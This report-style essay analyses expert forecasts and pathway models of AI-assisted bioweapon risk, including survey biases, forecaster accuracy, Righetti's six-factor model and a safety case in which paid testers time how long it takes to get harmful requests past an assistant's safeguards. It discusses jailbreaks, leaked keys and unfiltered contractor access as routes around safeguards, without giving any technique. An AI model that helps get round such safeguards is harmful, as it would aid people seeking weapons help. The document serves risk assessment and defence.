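Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and respondents' guesses about what the researcher wants cannot fully account for partition dependence. This fits the fault tree calculation, in which equal shares explain part of the effect but not most of it. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the topic and the people making the judgment.

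Experts who answer a survey may reasonably assume that its author listed the most important channels. If they do, their answers will partly repeat the author's opinion, and readers will mistake that opinion for the experts' independent view.

### Question designs that reduce the bias

One remedy is for the organiser to ask each expert for every channel they can think of and add the answers to the list before anyone gives probabilities. The results from both the students and the doctors are good evidence that naming causes leads people to give them more weight. The evidence that it makes estimates more accurate is much weaker, and the physicians in Tel Aviv overestimated all four outcomes when each was named. The researchers also supplied the extra causes in the fault tree and medical experiments. The experts' own suggestions can recover channels that some of them forgot, but not one that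 none of them can imagine, which would need a different kind of estimate.

Another remedy is to give different lists of causes to randomly chosen groups. If the two short car trees had been the only ones, an analyst could have seen from the gap between 14% and 77% that neither figure should be trusted. The average of the two, about 46%, is fairly close to the 39% that students with the full tree gave to the same three causes, which is encouraging but only one example. Agreement between the groups' estimates would be less informative, because all the lists might omit the same channel.

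An analyst can also use the mixture formula to estimate the weight on equal shares by comparing answers from two partitions. The invented judge gave everything except jailbreaks and exemptions 19% on the short list and 36% on the long one, a difference of 17 points. The equal share of those channels differed by 42 points. Dividing 17 by 42 gives the weight of 40%, which the analyst can then use to calculate the underlying belief of 10%. In practice, naming the channels would probably change the belief too, so this method would overestimate the weight on equal shares.

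An analyst can also ask for the complement, or the probability that the true cause is not one of those named. Reversing the question does little by itself, as the estimates of 78% for survival and 21% for death suggest. It can also introduce a new bias, because the equal share for a yes-or-no question is one half. The invented judge would answer 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%, or 26%. Redelmeier and colleagues instead recommend unpacking the complement, so that someone judging one possibility also sees its main alternatives. They think this may reduce overconfidence. Their head scan experiment is evidence that naming alternatives changes decisions, but not that it improves them.

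Anyone who reverses a question should keep the units the same. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various conditions were. Some were asked how many of every 100,000 people who had heart attacks would die. Their average answer was about 13,000, not far from the true figure of 16,250. Others estimated how many people survived a heart attack for each one who died. Their answers were equivalent to only 131 deaths per 100,000. For a rare event such as a biological catastrophe, a change of format could matter more than any of the biases discussed here.

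Simpler remedies look less promising. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess in people's answers is smaller when they judge frequencies rather than probabilities. But the car question asked for frequencies, out of 100 delayed trips, and the students still neglected the deleted causes, even though their instructions warned that the tree was probably incomplete.

Training may not help much either. In a related experiment on overconfidence, people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and expressing uncertainty before answering questions about causes of death. They improved somewhat, but still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers. Only 83% of those answers were right, while odds of 50 to 1 imply that 98% should be.

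### "Jailbreak, exemption, other"

Suppose a survey asks experts to assume that someone gets serious help with a biological weapon from an AI model by 2030, and to divide 100% probability among three routes: a jailbreak, an abused exemption and "other", which includes every other channel, known or unknown.

Jailbreaks probably get more publicity than other channels of misuse, which could inflate estimates of their share of the risk. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of how many died from each cause correlated at about 0.7 with the number of deaths the papers reported, and the link remained strong after the researchers adjusted for the true number of deaths. They caution that public opinion may also influence what newspapers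 report. Experts on AI misuse know more than newspaper readers, but much of what they know about attacks also comes from published cases. Jailbreaks may deserve the largest share anyway, at least for models behind a guard, since Anthropic considers public jailbreaks the most likely of its eight variants.

The estimate for exemptions may be the most inflated. Few experts outside the AI companies know much about them, and people lean more towards equal shares when they know less. An expert who thought the right share for exemptions was 3%, and gave the same 40% weight to equal shares, would report 15%. The category is also ambiguous. Some experts would count a leaked key from an exempt customer as an abused exemption, as Anthropic does, while others would put it under "other". The contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological filters had no exemption, but a respondent might easily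 count them under exemptions.

The error in "other" is harder to predict. An expert who works on open-weight models will think of them at once and may give "other" most of the total, while a specialist in jailbreaks may give it a token few per cent. If the survey reports only the average, readers can't tell whether the experts disagree about the danger or were thinking of different things.

A better survey would define each category and start by asking the experts to write down the routes they consider possible. It would then give half of them the three categories and the other half a longer list. It would also ask some of them for the overall probability of an attack before they see any list, because the shortened car trees lowered people's estimates of the total. It would have the experts divide "other" into routes they can name and routes that nobody has named. The figure for unnamed routes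 would be little more than a guess, but readers could see it separately from the experts' views on open-weight models.

The main drawback is that splitting a small panel leaves few people in each group. With forty experts, only twenty would see each version of the list, and a modest difference between the versions could be due to chance. A large difference should still be visible, as it was among the 29 mechanics.

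## What forecasters said in 2025 and 2026

No published survey appears to have asked experts to divide the risk of AI-assisted biological misuse among channels, with or without an "other" option. Forecasters have instead estimated the overall risk of particular outcomes. The most detailed estimates come from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The 2025 panel

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most of the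 experts had a doctorate, and 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

The institute asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%. They then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some new capability, such as passing a particular test by early 2026. In the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5%. Some of the other capabilities had effects of similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

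In its follow-up study, the institute defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If the 2025 panel understood the phrase the same way, AI misuse through all channels combined makes up only part of the 0.3%.

The jump to 1.5% may also reflect more than the danger from the capability itself. Someone asked to assume that AI will match top virologists by early 2026 may conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected in every field, and raise the estimate for that reason too. An expert who gave exactly these two answers must also have thought the scenario fairly unlikely. If AI had more than a 20% chance of passing the test in time, that scenario alone would contribute more than 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, which is already the expert's estimate for all scenarios combined.

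### The safeguard scenario

In another scenario, the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living human virus. The median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two countermeasures. In one, AI developers had to keep the weights of frontier models private and had safeguards against jailbreaks. In the other, major economies required companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The share of the increase that the countermeasures removed is

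(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 / 0.95 ≈ 89%.

For this scenario, the experts were asked to assume that some of the best-known channels for misuse were closed or much harder to use. The remaining 11%, or 0.1 percentage points, therefore does not measure the actual risk from channels that the countermeasures did not address, although an outcome-level estimate includes those channels in principle. The assumption of closed weights is particularly strong, because companies have released several powerful open models since the survey. It is also easy to miss, because the Forecasting Research Institute mentions only "anti-jailbreaking measures" and DNA screening in its list of key findings and gives the requirement for closed weights further down.

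The experts had to decide for themselves what to assume about channels other than jailbreaks. One might have assumed that a company with good protection against jailbreaks would also have secure servers and honest exempt users, while another might have allowed for some risk of theft and leaked keys. Anthropic's safeguards, for instance, were missing from its contractor platforms for eleven months. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic met the scenario's condition during that time.

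The remaining 0.1 points also include failures of the countermeasures, such as a jailbreak that still works or a dangerous order that a DNA company fails to notice. The 89% probably includes some of the risk from unlisted channels, because DNA screening can stop attackers however they got help from an AI model. It can also stop attackers who never used one. Suppose screening cut the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then account for 0.2 points of the final 0.4%, twice the figure from simple subtraction, and the countermeasures would have removed 79% of the risk from AI.

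The 0.4% figure also does not show how much each countermeasure contributed. Asking about each channel separately might not help, because an attacker who loses one channel may switch to another. If a jailbreak and an open model would each give an attacker everything they needed, closing only one would not reduce the risk, but closing both would remove it. Experts asked about each closure separately would correctly answer that it made no difference, and an analyst who added up their answers would wrongly conclude that the two channels were harmless.

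The figures are also too imprecise for a difference of 0.1 points to mean much. The median was 1.5% if AI did well on a troubleshooting test, but 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, which sounds far worse. Some experts may have given a higher estimate for the test because they thought it measured help for skilled attackers. Otherwise, these medians can most likely shift by a few tenths of a point without reflecting a real difference in risk.

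### The virology test

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer language model, says the test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. It also says the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Human experts answered 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly. The 2025 panel considered whether AI could match the best of five teams, which is a stricter standard than matching the average expert.

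The institute tested AI models against that standard because the experts had attached so much risk to it, according to the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team as of April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. AI had probably also met another of the panel's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

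The experts' mistake about the date is a reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5%, even though the condition for that estimate has come true. If they expected no AI to pass the test until after 2030, they probably imagined that only a much more powerful AI would pass it. Had they known that a model from early 2025 could do so, some would presumably have considered the test a weaker sign of danger.

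The follow-up study offers some support for this view. It began no earlier than August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. That forecast would have been much higher if the new forecasters had thought that passing the test raised the risk fivefold. The criteria were also slightly broader, since either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage would count. However, the two studies surveyed different people, and some in the second may not have known about o3's result.

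### The laboratory trial

The follow-up study concerned a trial that tested people instead of models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without classifier guards. The trial therefore gives some idea of what a novice could do after getting past those guards by any channel.

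The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect of AI precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

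The AI group made more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

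Several findings suggest that participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Novices may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong, or not know what to ask next. This could explain why a model can match virologists on their own questions but help beginners little. But in the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more were no more successful, so extra use alone would probably not have changed the result.

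Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models are improving and people are learning to use them. But the trial could also make an attack look easier than it is, because participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises without combining them into one project.

### Forecasts of the trial

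Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
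| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 27% forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. If each person had had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer successes would happen in about one in a million trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group may have been about right, because at that rate five or fewer successes would happen about 9% of the time.

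The forecasters expected the AI group to succeed about 2.25 times as often as the internet group, a ratio within the trial's confidence interval. The trial showed that the tasks were harder than most forecasters thought, but it did not show that their estimate of AI's relative benefit was wrong.

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately. Parry and colleagues are cautious about concluding that generalists are more reliable than specialists, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists' medians imply that AI makes success 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.4 than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. The virologists might therefore be the better guide to what AI adds, but the pooled estimate is too uncertain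 to establish this.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and again estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

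These are small changes for a group whose forecast for the AI arm had been five times too high. A small change is reasonable, though, because the trial tested mid-2025 models while the question was about 2028, and because untrained people working alone are only one source of the risk.

The forecasters' answers about hypothetical future trials give a rough idea of how much of the risk they attributed to novices. They put the risk at 0.3% if 5% of people with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. If a share *f* of the 0.3% grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed, multiplying success by five multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4*f*. For the risk to rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, *f* must be about a third. The answer for 50% success gives almost the same share, 37%.

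On this reading, the forecasters attributed about a third of the risk to novices who use AI and the rest to causes such as accidents, trained attackers and states. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the medians as if they came from one person, but it suggests that even a perfect trial of novices would leave most of the forecast risk unexamined.

The forecasters did not expect the most dangerous of these results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for a repeat in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has been passing written tests faster than most forecasters expected, and that the same could happen here.

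### Errors in both directions

The 2025 panel expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, and the later forecasters expected novices with AI to do better in a laboratory than they did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, an analyst can't use them to adjust the groups' risk estimates up or down. The errors also don't cancel out, because they concern different quantities and were made by mostly different people.

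Both errors could come from one belief, that an AI's performance on expert tests matches the practical help it gives beginners. Someone who believes this will assume that only a very capable assistant could pass such a test. They will therefore expect AI to take a long time to pass, and overestimate how much an AI that has passed can help. If this was the mistake, it most weakens forecasts that translate a test score into a risk, such as the 1.5%. But the trial shows a gap between test scores and practical help only for novices. It did not include trained scientists, like those in Anthropic's September cases, who can recognise a bad answer and may benefit much more.

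Both errors came to light within about a year because the questions were resolved quickly. The estimates of epidemic risk will not be checked that soon. It would take roughly 250 years without an epidemic of this kind to make an estimate of 1.5% a year twenty times less plausible, relative to one of 0.3%, than it was at the start. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, lists how to check expert estimates against reality as a key unsolved problem. It adds that different groups of experts disagree so much that even the human estimates are an uncertain standard.

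The workshop discussed using language models in place of the experts as a shortcut. Some participants worried that nobody had shown this works. The shortcut raises a further concern for unlisted channels, because a model learns from published text and would probably give jailbreaks the same prominence that publications do.

The forecasts are still useful for broad comparisons. Two panels put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic nearer to one in several hundred than to one in ten, and both thought more capable AI would raise it. The first panel also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. The evidence doesn't support distinctions as fine as 0.2% versus 0.3%, or 0.3% versus 0.4%.

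### The spread behind the median

The median was 0.3%, but the forecasters in the follow-up disagreed widely. The middle half of their first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Even among the 15 who predicted the trial best, the middle half ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

With such a wide spread, the choice of average can matter more than any single forecaster's opinion. Suppose five people answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%. The ordinary mean is about 1.3%, because the highest answer dominates it. The geometric mean, which averages the answers on a scale of multiples, is about 0.09%. If an analyst believes that one of the five is right but has no idea which, the ordinary mean is the natural choice. It is also the average needed to calculate expected deaths. If all five have the same information and differ only through random error, the median or the geometric mean is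 more sensible. The same choice arises at every step of a pathway model that relies on a panel, including in the model from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

The median is particularly weak at reflecting channels that few forecasters know about. If the person who answered 5% knew of a serious channel that the other four had never considered, the median would be 0.3% whether that person said 5% or 50%. Ignoring extreme answers limits the influence of careless or eccentric forecasters, but it also discards the warning of a forecaster who is the only one to have noticed a channel.

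Discussion can help when only one expert knows of a risk, because that person can tell the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and give estimates, which the organisers then combine. Each expert also gives a range of uncertainty, but it applies only "within the bounds of the model", so even a wide range doesn't account for a step missing from the model.

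In the follow-up, the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's predictions, and the range of their risk estimates became much narrower. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that information builds consensus. Some of the narrowing could also have come from forecasters moving towards the group's view.

The result also depends on whom the organisers invite. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues against relying on an earlier survey because its panel was very small and selected for concern about existential risks. The institute's 2025 panel was larger and more varied, but people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may still be more worried than the average biologist.

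### Why "other" is not what remains after subtraction

Medians also cause problems when a survey has separate questions for the total and for its parts. In this invented example, three experts agree that the total risk is 1% and that three channels account for all of it, but disagree about which channel contributes the most.

| | Jailbreak | Exemption | Open model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
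| Expert B | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Expert C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The medians for the three channels add up to 0.3%. An analyst who subtracted this from the median total would conclude that the experts assigned 0.7% to "other", when none of them assigned it anything. The subtraction can also understate "other". If each expert instead gave 0% to a different channel and 0.5% to each of the remaining two, the three medians would add up to 1.5% and the subtraction would give minus 0.5% for "other".

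*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a subtraction of this kind, using forecasts from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It takes the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, subtracts their estimate for genetically engineered pathogens, and infers that they put the risk from everything else at 0.9%. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens after the main tournament, so opinions could have changed in between. If the two forecasts are medians, the difference between them may not match what any superforecaster believed.

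An analyst can avoid the problem by subtracting separately for each expert and then averaging the results, or by using means, which do add up when the same people answer every question. Either method gives zero for "other" in the table.

### The closest surveys to a division by channel

Some surveys divide up the risk in other ways. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 2022 tournament had separate questions for natural and engineered pathogens. The median estimate for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biorisk experts. These categories describe where a pathogen comes from, not how an attacker might have gained access to an AI model.

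*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A survey of channels would need a similar format, but these points show how severe the experts expected the harm to be, not how it would come about.

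Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that these experts saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That is roughly 3% a year over about four years, ten times the institute's 0.3%. Much of the gap could come from the definitions. The 12% forecast covers more than biology, and it defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

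A survey that divided biological risk by channel would need a different panel. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that have never happened. It therefore recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. These specialists can judge what an attacker could do with an AI model's help, but they have no special knowledge of leaked keys, exempt accounts or contractor platforms. Security staff at AI companies know the most about these channels, but they may be bound by confidentiality, and their employers have an interest in the answer. The panel would therefore also need outside computer security specialists who could question what they said.

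## Two models that turn pathways into probabilities

A pathway model requires an answer at every step, including who would cause an epidemic and how, so its estimate is easier to criticise than a forecast that gives only a probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, estimates how much a capable AI model without safeguards would add to the risk from lone attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate how much of such a risk remains once its safeguards are running.

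### Righetti's six factors

Righetti considers a single kind of attack. One person, or a group of up to five, makes a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles such as the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. He estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

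| Factor | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| L | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Earlier expert estimates, a survey, error rates in work such as surgery |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% | Past terrorist plots, major heists, a survey |
| R, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Past attacks, attempts to assassinate US presidents, a survey |
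| E | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private conversations with experts, a published risk assessment |
| D | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Past epidemics |

Righetti considers the evidence good for A and D, fair for O and poor for the other three. Where there are too few historical cases, he uses comparable ones. To estimate how long attackers would keep trying, for example, he started from the planning times of past terrorist plots and checked the result against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He concluded that the share still trying roughly halves each time the effort doubles. This affects L because he expects most of the science graduates who succeed to have worked at it for a year or more.

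The figure for motivation involves the most personal judgement. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates from past cases that resemble this kind of attack, and about 0.1 from presidential assassination attempts. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100, which he thought so unreasonable that they may have misread the question. He settled on 0.03. For E, he combined three rough judgements to get 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He withheld most of the reasoning because it is sensitive, which is responsible but prevents outsiders from checking it.

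### From 0.15% to 1.0%

With these inputs, the model gives a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attack and 2,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti then imagines an AI model that passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a moderately complex virus by 10 percentage points. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. If such a model had no safeguards, the yearly probability would rise to about 1.0% and expected deaths to 14,000.

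The higher figure assumes a result that nobody has yet reported. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no such gain on its main measure.

Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives the number of deaths per epidemic that the headline implies:

12,000 / (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million.

This is well below the 2.5 million that Righetti enters for D, probably because 2.5 million is a mean, whereas his headline results are medians from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. His range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the values follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of high values, their median is 1 million and their mean is about 2.7 million.

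The difference matters because "expected deaths" normally refers to the mean. For the scenario with AI, Righetti's simulated range runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If those results are also roughly log-normal, their mean is about four times their median, and the increase in expected deaths is closer to 50,000 than 12,000. The higher figure depends heavily on the worst few per cent of outcomes, where the model is least reliable.

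### Which inputs dominate

Multiplying Righetti's central estimates for each group shows where the risk comes from. These totals differ slightly from his because he reports medians from simulations.

| | Yearly chance without advanced AI | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

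Biologists account for three quarters of the risk at first, and for about a fifth once AI has helped everyone.

Only part of the increase follows directly from the imagined trial. If the success rate of science graduates rose from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, the total would reach 0.47%, about a third of the way to 1.14%. Righetti also doubles the success rate of biologists and multiplies everyone else's by ten. He doubles the motivation of the two less expert groups, reasoning that more people will try something they expect to work. Without this last change, the total would be 0.69%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on an assumption about motivation, which researchers cannot check by testing an AI model.

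O stays the same, even though the second test is about planning, because Righetti assumes that better plans would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the additional people. He writes that he raised O to 50% for the less expert groups, because anyone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably capable in other ways too, but his tables use 26%. With 50%, the total in the AI scenario would be about 2%.

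He makes this adjustment to address a general problem with multiplying many steps, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People tend to judge each step as if it applied to an average person, when only unusually able and determined people have got that far, so the resulting product is too low.

Motivation also contributes most of the uncertainty. For biologists, Righetti's range for R runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. His ranges for A and L each span a factor of 10, and those for O and E are narrower. If the factors are independent and log-normal, each contributes variance in proportion to the square of its range's width on a logarithmic scale, so R accounts for about 60% of the variance in the probability of an epidemic caused by a biologist. Measuring perfectly what AI adds in the laboratory would not reduce the uncertainty in R. Righetti thinks government agencies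 with secret information may be able to narrow its range.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates were a rise in annual probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, and in deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The abstract of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* on GovAI's website attributes the same two percentages to Righetti himself, with about 10,000 deaths, so the headline result seems to differ between versions. His agreement with the reviewers is only modest support for the result, because they had read his draft and its reasoning first, and some of them disagreed so much that their ranges for the same input did not overlap. His baseline is also within a factor of two of the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3%, but he used answers from the same survey for several of his inputs.

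### The attackers and pathways left out

Righetti lists the threats he does not model: larger terrorist groups, state programmes, weapons that are not contagious, attacks on crops, stolen or purchased pathogens, accidental releases, and the use of a weapon for blackmail. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He chose contagious viruses because they could kill the most people. He therefore suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a model, though this holds only if his estimate for lone attackers is not too high.

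An opinion article in Time argues that the field as a whole focuses too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and that threats from states and terrorist groups receive dangerously little attention. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, attributes the article to Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank. Anthropic's September cases support their view to some extent, since they involved scientists in institutions, whom a model of lone attackers does not describe.

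The model also has no channels. Its figure of 1.0% assumes that nothing stops attackers from getting the AI model's full help, so for lone attackers it covers every channel, known or unknown. Channels become important when someone asks how far safeguards reduce the figure. If a share *h* of attackers get the help anyway, and the rest are no more dangerous than before, the yearly risk is roughly

0.15% + *h* × 0.85%.

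That is 0.24% if *h* is a tenth and 0.58% if it is a half. Righetti does not estimate *h*.

### How the safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote theirs for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. They measure the safeguards' effect by how much longer it takes an attacker to get help, on the theory that most attackers will give up if it takes too long.

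The developer first has specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. It then pays testers to get the requests past the safeguards, and records how many each tester has gotten answered after each hour of work. The testers may use anything a real novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale online. If a tester does something that would get an attacker banned, the tester keeps the account, but the developer adds the hours an attacker would need to get a new one to the tester's recorded time. The result is a curve, E(*r*), for the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

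Specialists then estimate the other inputs. They judge how many attempts to expect each year (*a*) and how much damage a successful one would do (*D*). They also draw a curve *p*(*t*) for the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time *t*, and a distribution *f*(*t*) for the time attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

In words, the integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience.

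The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Only the curve *p*(*t*) changes between the two. To get the curve for the guarded assistant, the developer starts with the curve for an unguarded one and moves each point later by the delay the safeguards cause. For example, if an attacker would make ten requests a day, and getting the first 100 past the safeguards takes ten extra days, the attacker reaches on day 20 the chance of success they would otherwise have reached on day 10. Some attackers will have given up by then.

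The developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below a chosen threshold. After release, the developer keeps the testers working and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month of finding it. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to see whether a month is fast enough. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

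Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed. In Righetti's model, by contrast, easier success attracts more attackers, and nearly half of his increase comes from this. Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded assistant, and only spend longer on them. That assumption fails if an attacker switches to another source of help. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but believe a developer can choose the inputs cautiously enough to compensate.

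### The claims without numbers

All of these calculations support the claim that the assistant will not add too much risk by helping novices along one specified pathway, provided that its safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues label this part of the argument C2. To conclude that the assistant is safe, the developer needs two more claims.

C1 is the claim that the assistant adds no risk outside that pathway, including from state programmes, trained scientists, other kinds of weapon and anything nobody has thought of. Its only support is an expert assessment of tests of the model's capabilities, whereas C2 has eleven numbered claims beneath it, several with detailed evidence. Only C1 covers unknown threats, and it has no probability attached, so the final estimate leaves out completeness uncertainty. Capability tests are also an odd basis for C1, because they cover only tasks that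 somebody thought to include.

The wording of C1 also matters. In their summary, Clymer and colleagues say that the assistant can pose risks only through the specified pathway. In the full argument, they say that no other pathway can raise the risk above the threshold. The second version is easier to defend but does not support the conclusion, because pathways that each stay below the threshold can exceed it together. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 expected deaths a year, the specified pathway could add 900 and the others 200, for a total of 1,100.

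C3, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, has no number either. The evidence for it is the developer's own procedures and the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's contractor gap came from one of the company's own settings and lasted eleven months. A promise to fix problems within a month of identifying them gives no protection before then.

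The safety case applies only to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Clymer and colleagues exclude the argument that open-weight models may offset their danger by making society more resilient, for instance by helping defenders. Their method could not assess a downloaded model, because users can remove the safeguards that the testers would be timing. But a hosted assistant's marginal risk still falls as open models improve, even though this makes nobody safer.

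### An unlisted channel

An invented example shows how much one missing channel can matter. Assume that attackers use whichever channel takes the least time, and that the time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 hours. The share who persist when the cheapest channel takes *c* hours is then

e^(−*c*/50).

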